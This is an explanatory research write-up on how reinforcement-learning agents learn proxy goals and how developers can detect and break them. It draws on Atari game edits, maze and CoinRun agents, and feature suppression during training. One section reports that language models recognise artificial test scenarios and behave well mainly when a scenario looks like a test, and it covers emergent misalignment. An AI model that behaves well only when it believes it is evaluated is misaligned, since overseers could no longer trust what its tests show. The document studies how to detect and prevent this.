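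Inspecting an agent may also reveal a problem that no environment factor can fix. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a young kangaroo, but agents learned to stay at the bottom punching monkeys because that earns more points. Moving the monkeys around would not have changed that. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress toward the young kangaroo, and the agents then completed the level.

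### An earlier reading of Pong

Six years earlier, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, had reached a different conclusion about a Pong agent. They made saliency maps by blurring, with this score for each patch of the screen:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the sequence of frames up to now, I′ is the same sequence with a patch of the last frame blurred, and π is the list of the network's action scores.

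The agent won more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's paddle, and did not highlight the ball. After the shot, the map centered on the ball, although by then neither paddle could affect the outcome. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent always behaved the same way.

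A developer would respond differently to each of these readings. If the agent has memorized a series of moves, the developer would make the game less predictable, for example by varying the opponent's reactions; if it follows the opponent's paddle, they would break the link between the paddle and the ball. The later importance maps, which marked all three objects, would have suggested that nothing needed fixing.

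The two teams could both be right about their own agents. Delfosse and colleagues used a version of the game that randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which would disrupt a memorized series of moves. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent with a memory and blurred only the latest frame. The agent could have remembered the ball's position and direction, in which case blurring the ball once would hardly matter. A low value on the map is therefore weak evidence that the agent was ignoring the ball.

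Editing the game could distinguish these explanations. If the experimenters changed the ball's direction halfway across the screen, an agent repeating memorized moves would make the same moves as before, while an agent tracking the ball would adjust. To distinguish tracking the ball from following the opponent, they would also have to keep the opponent from reacting to the change.

### Editing a game without its source code

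The edited versions of Pong belong to *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a collection that started with 50 variations on 16 Atari games. The games' source code is not openly available, so the researchers worked out which cells of the game's memory hold which quantities and overwrote them while the game was running. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, setting cells 77 to 86 to zero turns all the cars black.

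An engineer who matches a feature to memory by correlation alone can pick the wrong cell. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle, so both would correlate perfectly with a feature that tracks the opponent. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 does nothing, because the game doesn't use that value and replaces it at the next time step.

To stop the opponent, the researchers had to find the right cell and then write a rule that holds the opponent's paddle still when the ball is moving toward the agent. An automatic search over the game's existing settings could not have produced this version. No setting controlled whether the opponent followed the ball, so someone had to suspect that link first and then build a way to break it.

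### Small edits and large drops in score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. It tested agents trained only on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames, on 32 of the variations. The table gives some scores for three training algorithms, first in the original game and then in the edited one.

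| Game | Edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing | Player is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout | Ball and paddle are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | Cars do not move | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders | Shields are one pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
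| Space Invaders | Shields are three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculated the change in performance relative to random play. If M is the agent's score and R is the score of a random player, the change is

((M_edited − R_edited) − (M_original − R_original)) / |M_original − R_original|

For example, if a random player scores −20 in both versions of Pong, PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is a drop from 38 to 5 points above random. The relative change is (5 − 38)/38, or about −87%.

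A large drop could mean that the edited game is harder. To check this, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people. Each practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an edited version. Compared with the original, scores on the edited version were considerably higher in 13 of the games, slightly lower in one, and noticeably lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the edit changed the maze. Most of these edits therefore made the games easier for people, so the agents' failures need another explanation.

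For a developer, the comparisons between edits are more useful than the overall drop. In Breakout, recoloring the bricks hardly affects DQN and PPO, but recoloring the ball and paddle affects them greatly. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by one pixel lowers DQN's score by more than two thirds, and few people would have thought to randomize that. Because the agents are already trained, an engineer can test many edits with little compute, then look inside the network for the features behind the largest drops.

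But a drop in score does not show that the agent was pursuing a proxy, because it may have lost the ability to play at all. The PPO agents saw the games in grayscale, so painting the Boxing player red could have made the player harder to distinguish from the background. The human participants, who saw the game in color, would not have noticed. The Pong result is easier to interpret because a specific hypothesis about the opponent predicted it in advance.

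The results also depend on the algorithm. In Pong, five of the six deep-learning algorithms that Blüml and colleagues tested scored −13 or lower when the opponent stopped moving, but IMPALA's score fell by only three points. They suggest several aspects of IMPALA's training that might explain its robustness, but did not test them separately. A pilot trained with PPO would have led the developer to vary the opponent's movement, which an IMPALA agent may not have needed. If the pilot had been trained with IMPALA and the final agent with PPO, the pilot would have revealed almost nothing about the proxy that the final agent learned.

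### Training on the edited games

The agents in the 2025 study trained only on the original games, so the study does not test whether variations improve training. The 2024 *HackAtari* experiments come closer to testing this. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on either the original game or one edited version, then tested them. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

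| Game and edit | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on edit | Trained and tested on edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway, all cars the same color | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |
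| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, training on the edited game raised the score in that game by about 31 points. An agent trained against a lazy opponent can't have used the opponent's paddle to follow the approaching ball, so it must have learned another way to intercept it, most likely by watching the ball. This is good evidence that the original agents could have learned the intended strategy but had no incentive to.

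Removing the dangers from Kangaroo and Donkey Kong makes both games very easy for a person, who can walk to the end of the level. But a beginning agent learns from the rewards it happens to find, and in these versions it found none. Random play also scored zero. When a developer removes an object to break a proxy, it is worth checking that random play still earns some reward.

These experiments used one fixed variation at a time, so they do not test domain randomization. The researchers did not report how the agents trained on edited games performed in the originals. A fixed edit can also introduce a new proxy, as the original game did. For example, an agent that has only faced a lazy opponent might learn to depend on the opponent's laziness.

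Training on the exact conditions of the test may not always be best either. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024), which studied much simpler agents, found cases where agents did better in an altered game if they had trained in a different version. For example, in a Pac-Man game with teleporting ghosts, agents trained with randomly moving ghosts outscored agents trained with teleporting ones. These results don't contradict the Pong result, because the paper changed how the games behave and its changes weren't meant to break a proxy. But they do suggest that a developer should compare several training mixtures instead of assuming that the one closest to deployment will work best.

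For Pong, experimenters could test this directly by training one set of agents against the ordinary opponent and another against an opponent that stops in a random share of episodes. They would then test both sets with the opponent invisible, a change neither set encountered in training. One edit needs to be kept out of training because agents can overfit to the variations meant to test them, as Blüml and colleagues warn about their own collection.

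## Proxies that no single parameter controls

An engineer may find a feature, label it correctly, and confirm that the agent relies on it, yet still have no parameter to randomize. This happens when every simulator parameter either leaves the feature's response unchanged (failing the earlier sensitivity condition) or also changes several other things the agent needs (failing the specificity condition).

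In CoinRun, the lack of a single parameter that controls the proxy would hardly matter, because the developer can move the coin whatever the proxy is. It is a problem when the proxy moves with the goal, or when the developer can't move the goal.

### Five ways to lack a parameter

The simplest case is an object that the simulator can't draw, such as the jewelry that may explain one of SEDE's failures. No combination of head angle, lighting and eye color can add an earring to a simulated face, so the developer can't vary the jewelry or confirm that it caused the failure.

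A proxy can also be a relation between things that each have their own setting. The walking distance from a maze agent to its target depends on both positions and on the walls between them, so two squares that nearly touch on the screen can be 30 steps apart. Moving the target changes its walking distance and straight-line distance from the agent, as well as its distance from every corner.

Other proxies depend on what the agent has already done. One CoinRun network memorized how many time steps were left, and no parameter sets how long an agent takes to reach the coin. The frame at step t depends on the agent's earlier actions as well as on the parameters θ and the seed ω:

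x_t = S(θ, ω, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

An agent that learns to run faster will see the coin earlier, even if the developer changes nothing. The maximum episode length is a parameter, but it only cuts episodes off. To separate time from progress, the developer would have to hold the character still for a random number of steps, or start some episodes partway through a level.

The rules of the task can tie the proxy to the goal. In the Keys and Chests game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the goal is to open chests, each of which uses up a key, and the proxy is to collect keys. No level can separate the two completely, because the agent needs keys to open chests. With K keys and C chests within reach, it can open at most min(K, C) chests. The ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth collecting. A level with 10 keys and 3 chests also allows three openings, but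 collecting the other seven keys wastes time. The developer can discourage the proxy only by changing the number of keys relative to the number of chests.

Finally, a feature may respond to a pattern of pixels that means nothing to people, as when a curved background shape beside a wall was briefly mistaken for a coin. The code has settings for coins, walls and background art, but none for that arrangement of pixels. Several unrelated settings may produce the pattern together, and the developer may not have a word for it.

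### Cheese, corners and distances

The clearest example of a relation comes from an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area of squares at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested the agent with cheese placed anywhere in the maze and examined its network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In some mazes the agent went to the cheese, and in others it ignored it and headed for the top right corner.

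They first tried to predict the agent's choice from the layout of the maze, using about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. The table shows how much accuracy depends on each one.

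| Distance left out of the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Straight line from the cheese to the top right corner | 75.9% |
| Walking distance from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The last two distances are strongly correlated, so each can largely stand in for the other in a regression. To test walking distance separately, Mini and colleagues compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances but routes of different lengths. The agent was far less likely to go for the cheese in the maze with the longer route. They are less sure that the straight-line distance from the decision square matters, but suspect it does. An agent that was only trying to reach the cheese quickly would have no use for that distance, since it can't walk through walls.

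Mini and colleagues then looked for the features involved. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. They inspected the maps and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, along with something else that affects behavior a little.

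A broader test, averaged over all the open squares in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was at a random location and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than the researchers had hoped.

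They could also redirect the agent by changing a single number. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5, and the agent often walked toward the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the direct path to a target:

P = (π(a₁) · π(a₂) · … · π(a_t))^(1/t)

A path of four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 0.52, so one unlikely step lowers the score considerably. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all targets, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways to detect cheese.

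### Which maze parameter matches?

The cheese's position matches the 11 channels well, because moving the cheese in a finished maze changes their activity without changing the walls, and affects the agent's choice partly through them. But since the cheese is the goal, a developer who found only these channels would correctly conclude that the agent relies on the cheese, and might see nothing to fix. That developer might miss the problem, which is how the agent weighs the cheese against the corner.

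No parameter moves the corner by itself. Some mazes are smaller than the 25-by-25 grid and have padding around them, so changing a maze's size would move its corner on the screen, but it would also change the number of walls and the length of every route. Walking distance is also hard to change by itself. Each maze has exactly one route between any two squares, so closing a gap cuts off part of the maze. To lengthen a route, the developer has to close one gap and open another, which usually changes other routes.

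The developer can still weaken the link by placing the cheese farther from the corner, without finding a parameter for the proxy. But the evidence suggests that widening this one range may not be enough. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for 13 networks, trained with cheese in regions from 3 by 3 up to 15 by 15 squares. In all 13, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when it lay farther from the corner or at the end of a longer route. The regressions show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Even the largest region covers only part of the grid, so training with cheese placed anywhere in the maze might have removed the effect.

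In their own maze game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues held the walls and the starting square fixed and tried many cheese positions. As they made distinguishing levels more common in training, or used better training methods, the agent reached the cheese at a growing share of these positions. A distance-based proxy can therefore weaken gradually, and an agent that passes a test with the cheese near the corner may still fail when the cheese is farther from it.

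A more direct approach treats the relation as a property of the whole level. A program can generate thousands of mazes, calculate the three distances for each, and select mazes so that short and long distances occur in every combination. This needs no new simulator setting, but someone has to know which distances to calculate. In this case the researchers found them by watching the agent, and the features alone would not have been enough.

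### Test scenarios that look artificial

Language-model agents have a similar problem with a less tangible factor, whether a situation looks like a test. Developers test them on invented scenarios, such as one where the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct. A model may learn to use resemblance to a test as a proxy for when it should behave well. The proxy may fail once people use the model for real work, where a situation can call for good behavior without looking like a test.

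Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes features of this kind. The researchers compared the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. Several sparse dictionary features related to fake or fictional content were among those whose activity on misbehavior tests had grown most. One, labeled "fake or suspicious content", also made words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely in the model's output.

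To test whether the model's behavior relied on these features, the researchers inhibited them, and other directions that might represent being tested, on 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Without inhibition, the model called the scenario a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any one of the directions made such remarks less common, and inhibiting some of them also led to misbehavior, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Inhibiting ten random dictionary features at the same strength produced no misbehavior. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios, so inhibiting a single direction could undo most of the improvement between the two models.

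The features may matter less in normal operation than when they are inhibited. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, their activity only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Anthropic also notes that recognizing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without the model intending to deceive.

The model does seem to rely on these features to some extent, so a developer would want to vary how realistic the scenarios are. But realism has no single setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares three ways of building test scenarios:

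- from real coding sessions, either by continuing them or by reconstructing them
- from an invented situation, in a real coding environment where tools and code run
- from an invented situation in which another model also writes every user message and tool result

The researchers used two measures of how well the model could tell each type of test from real use. One was a score from three directions in its activations, and the other was the model's own rating, when asked afterward, of how likely the transcript was to be a test. For each measure, they calculated the probability that a random test transcript would score higher than a random real one, so 50% means the measure can't separate them.

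Both measures separated the fully simulated scenarios from real use most easily, but their results differed for the other scenarios. The activation score could not separate scenarios based on real sessions from the sessions themselves, while the model's ratings partly could. The ratings could not distinguish invented scenarios in a real coding environment from real use. A developer who relied on the activation score would therefore build scenarios from real sessions, while one who relied on the ratings would invent them and run real code. Part of the difference arises because the researchers used different real transcripts for different comparisons, and the two measures rank those transcripts in opposite orders.

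Removing words that mention testing is also not enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had grown dependent on the model. A natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, described the conversation as a graded synthetic exercise, although neither side had mentioned grading. Such text often contains invented details, but this theme recurred at several points. The activations came from an early version of the model, and the example doesn't show what made the conversation look artificial.

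These findings extend beyond one company. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that six openly available models from four families all distinguish tests from real use in some of their layers. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often remarked that it was being tested.

Artificial-looking scenarios combine several of the difficulties described earlier. Some dangerous situations have never occurred in recorded use, so a developer has no real transcript to build on, just as SEDE's simulator had no jewelry. A scenario can also look artificial because of what it is meant to test. Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on possible testing in about 6% of Anthropic's behavioral test transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. Developers most need to test those scenarios, and toning them down would change what the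 test measures.

### Adding a setting or editing the picture

If the simulator lacks a parameter, the developer can write one. In Pong, this meant adding a rule that stops the opponent. A language model can now write much of such code. New code can add a missing object or a random delay, but it can't easily separate keys from chests, because letting a chest open without a key would change the task.

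The developer still has to check that the new parameter changes nothing else. A language model could quickly write many candidate settings, and most of the work would then be checking them.

Using a model to write varied scenarios can also introduce a cue. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5, another Claude model turned about 1,450 short instructions into 2,900 investigations, far more than a person could write by hand. But the fully simulated scenarios among them were the easiest to tell from real use. If a developer trained on scenarios like these, the final model could learn to recognize their style and behave well only when that style appeared.

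Another option is to edit what the agent sees without changing the simulator. An image generator could remove a wall from each frame or add an earring to a face. More ambitiously, an agent could train inside a learned world model, a network that predicts the next frame from earlier frames and actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention generative environment models and world models as ways to train in a wide range of situations, but their experiments use neither, so it is unclear how well these would break a proxy.

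Both have a weakness. A world model trained on ordinary CoinRun recordings has no examples of a coin without the end wall nearby. If the developer asks for a coin in the middle of a level, the model has to extrapolate, and its most likely prediction may include a wall.

Image editing can also make the reward wrong. If the picture shows the coin on the left but the game still has it on the right, the agent earns reward for ignoring the coin it sees. Editing is safest for things that should not affect the correct action, such as background art or an opponent's paddle. It also suits unnamed pixel patterns, because the developer can shift, blur or recolor small parts of the frame without knowing which pattern matters, but the edits must leave enough detail for the agent to recognize the coin.

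### Choosing levels instead of settings

A developer who can't control a proxy may still be able to select levels where it differs from the goal. This is fairly simple when the feature is known. The frozen pilot plays many levels, and a program keeps those where the feature is active but the goal is absent, or the reverse. The developer then uses these levels more often in training.

Suppose a share α of levels separate the proxy from the goal, and the developer makes each of them w times as likely as before. Their new share is

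wα / (wα + 1 − α)

If α is 0.1%, raising the share to 10% requires a w of about 111. To find 100 different levels of this kind, the program has to generate about 100,000. This could take little compute if the feature can be read from the first frame, but a lot if the agent has to play each level. If α is zero, selection can't raise the share at all. Errors in the feature also affect which levels are selected. If a wall feature sometimes responds to tall ledges, the program will fill training with levels that have ledges and leave the wall where it was. No experiment described so far trained an agent on levels chosen by a feature's activation.

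The adversarial training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied selects levels without knowing the feature. It uses the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Training aims for the policy with the lowest regret when an adversary picks the worst levels for it. If a policy can observe the whole level, the best policy has zero regret in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has at most ε regret on any mixture of the available levels, however rare distinguishing levels were in training.

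Regret is a better target than low reward. An adversary that looks for low reward can choose levels where no policy could earn any, and the agent learns nothing from them. In a level with unreachable cheese, regret is zero because even the best policy earns no reward.

In practice, the adversary samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret for training. A more advanced version also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of the adversarial methods generalized correctly when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, whereas those trained with ordinary randomization needed about 10%.

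The main difficulty is estimating regret. The practical method uses the highest reward the agent has earned in a level instead of the best achievable reward. If the agent always chases the proxy, it may never have earned much, and the regret estimate will be close to zero in the levels that matter. This probably explains the poor result in Keys and Chests, where levels with few chests give the agent little chance to do well by accident.

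The approach suits proxies that are relations, because the adversary doesn't need a formula for the distance. It can also handle rules that tie the proxy and goal together, if the levels can vary enough that pursuing the proxy loses reward. But it assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels, and someone still has to make those levels possible, since an adversary that can edit only walls and cheese can't produce an earring.

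### Learning from levels without rewards

Sometimes a developer can collect observations in which the proxy and the goal differ but can't provide rewards for them. Armstrong and colleagues tested this case in CoinRun with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The method first learns from ordinary levels which situations earn reward. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right, and stores the first 50 time steps of each without any reward.

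ACE uses these images to produce two guesses about what earns reward. Both fit the original levels, but they differ on the new ones. In CoinRun, one guess corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. The researchers showed a person one high-scoring image for each guess and asked which was right. This choice was the only human feedback on the new levels. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen guess as its reward.

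The table, which includes the script and ordinary agent described earlier, gives results for 50,000 levels with moved coins. The cautious agent received no human feedback and maximized the average of the two guesses.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, cautious version | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

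The best agent also turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent had left behind. It achieved this improvement with very little information, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it produces its guesses or whether it would work as well in another game. Armstrong and colleagues mention a related published method that trains one network with several outputs and penalizes overlap between the outputs' predictions on unlabeled data.

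A developer who can edit CoinRun would do better to move some coins and keep the normal reward. ACE is more useful when the simulator lacks the relevant object but recordings from the real world contain it. In the jewelry case, these recordings might be unlabeled photographs of people with and without earrings. The developer has to find recordings in which the correlation fails, and a person has to recognize the right guess. Two images may not be enough to recognize it if the coin in the chosen image also lies on a ledge.

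### Suppressing the feature during training

The remaining option leaves the environment unchanged and stops the network from using the feature while it learns. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced a version for language models in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. The engineer first identifies directions that represent unwanted concepts. During further training, the method removes those directions from the activations at every step:

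h′ = (I − VVᵀ)h

The columns of V are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. After training, the model runs without this edit.

The calculation behind the method shows what it prevents. Suppose the next layer multiplies h′ by a weight matrix W, and δ is the error signal that training sends back to that layer. The update to W is proportional to δh′ᵀ. For any removed direction v, the response v · h′ is zero, so

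(δh′ᵀ)v = δ(h′ · v) = 0

Training therefore can't make this layer more sensitive to v. If the model needs some other concept to do the task, training will strengthen that one instead.

The best-known result concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Concept ablation fine-tuning made these answers about ten times less common without changing the training data or reducing performance on the narrow task. This is the strongest evidence that a developer can sometimes correct what a model learns even when there is no environment factor to vary.

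The method transfers less easily to pilot agents because it works on a trained model that already contains the unwanted direction and keeps it during further training. If the final agent starts from new random weights, the pilot's direction v has no meaning in its network. The developer would have to continue training the pilot, or find the feature again at several points during the final run. The agent may also need the feature for something legitimate, as the driving agent needed to see the car in front.

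A more serious objection is that training may move the proxy into other features. The formula blocks one direction in one layer, but earlier layers can learn to represent the same information along a direction u that the edit does not affect. Training does not discourage this if using the proxy still earns full reward. In CoinRun, blocking the end-wall direction might lead the network to use the coin, but it would earn just as much reward by using the right-hand edge of the screen or the elapsed time.

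Several findings make the objection plausible. The CoinRun network could still detect buzzsaws in other ways after the researchers removed its main one, and the maze agent could detect cheese through more than the 11 channels that Mini and colleagues found. Their result on the corner proxy is more worrying. They built a direction from the difference in activations between a maze with an open square at the extreme top right and the same maze without it. Adding this direction made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. So a direction can strengthen a proxy even if the proxy doesn't depend on it, and blocking that direction in training might achieve nothing.

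These results show that networks have backups, but they don't show that training creates new ones under suppression. The tenfold reduction in harmful answers is evidence against the objection, since further training did not fully restore the unwanted behavior by another route. But that training was short and started from a capable model that had other ways to do the task. An agent that trains for 200 million steps has far more opportunity to find a way around the edit. Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't settle the question either, because they inhibited features only after training.

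To test this directly, experimenters would train three sets of CoinRun agents from the same pilot, one with the wall feature suppressed, one with random directions suppressed, and one unchanged. The coin would be at the far right throughout training. They would then fit new probes for the wall throughout each network, delete the directions the probes identified, and test every agent with moved coins. If suppression had only relocated the proxy, the new probes would detect the wall along other directions, and the agents would still run past the coin.

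This test requires the developer to be able to move the coin. Suppression is most attractive when the developer can't produce any situation that separates the proxy from the goal, but then they also can't check whether the agent has stopped using the proxy.
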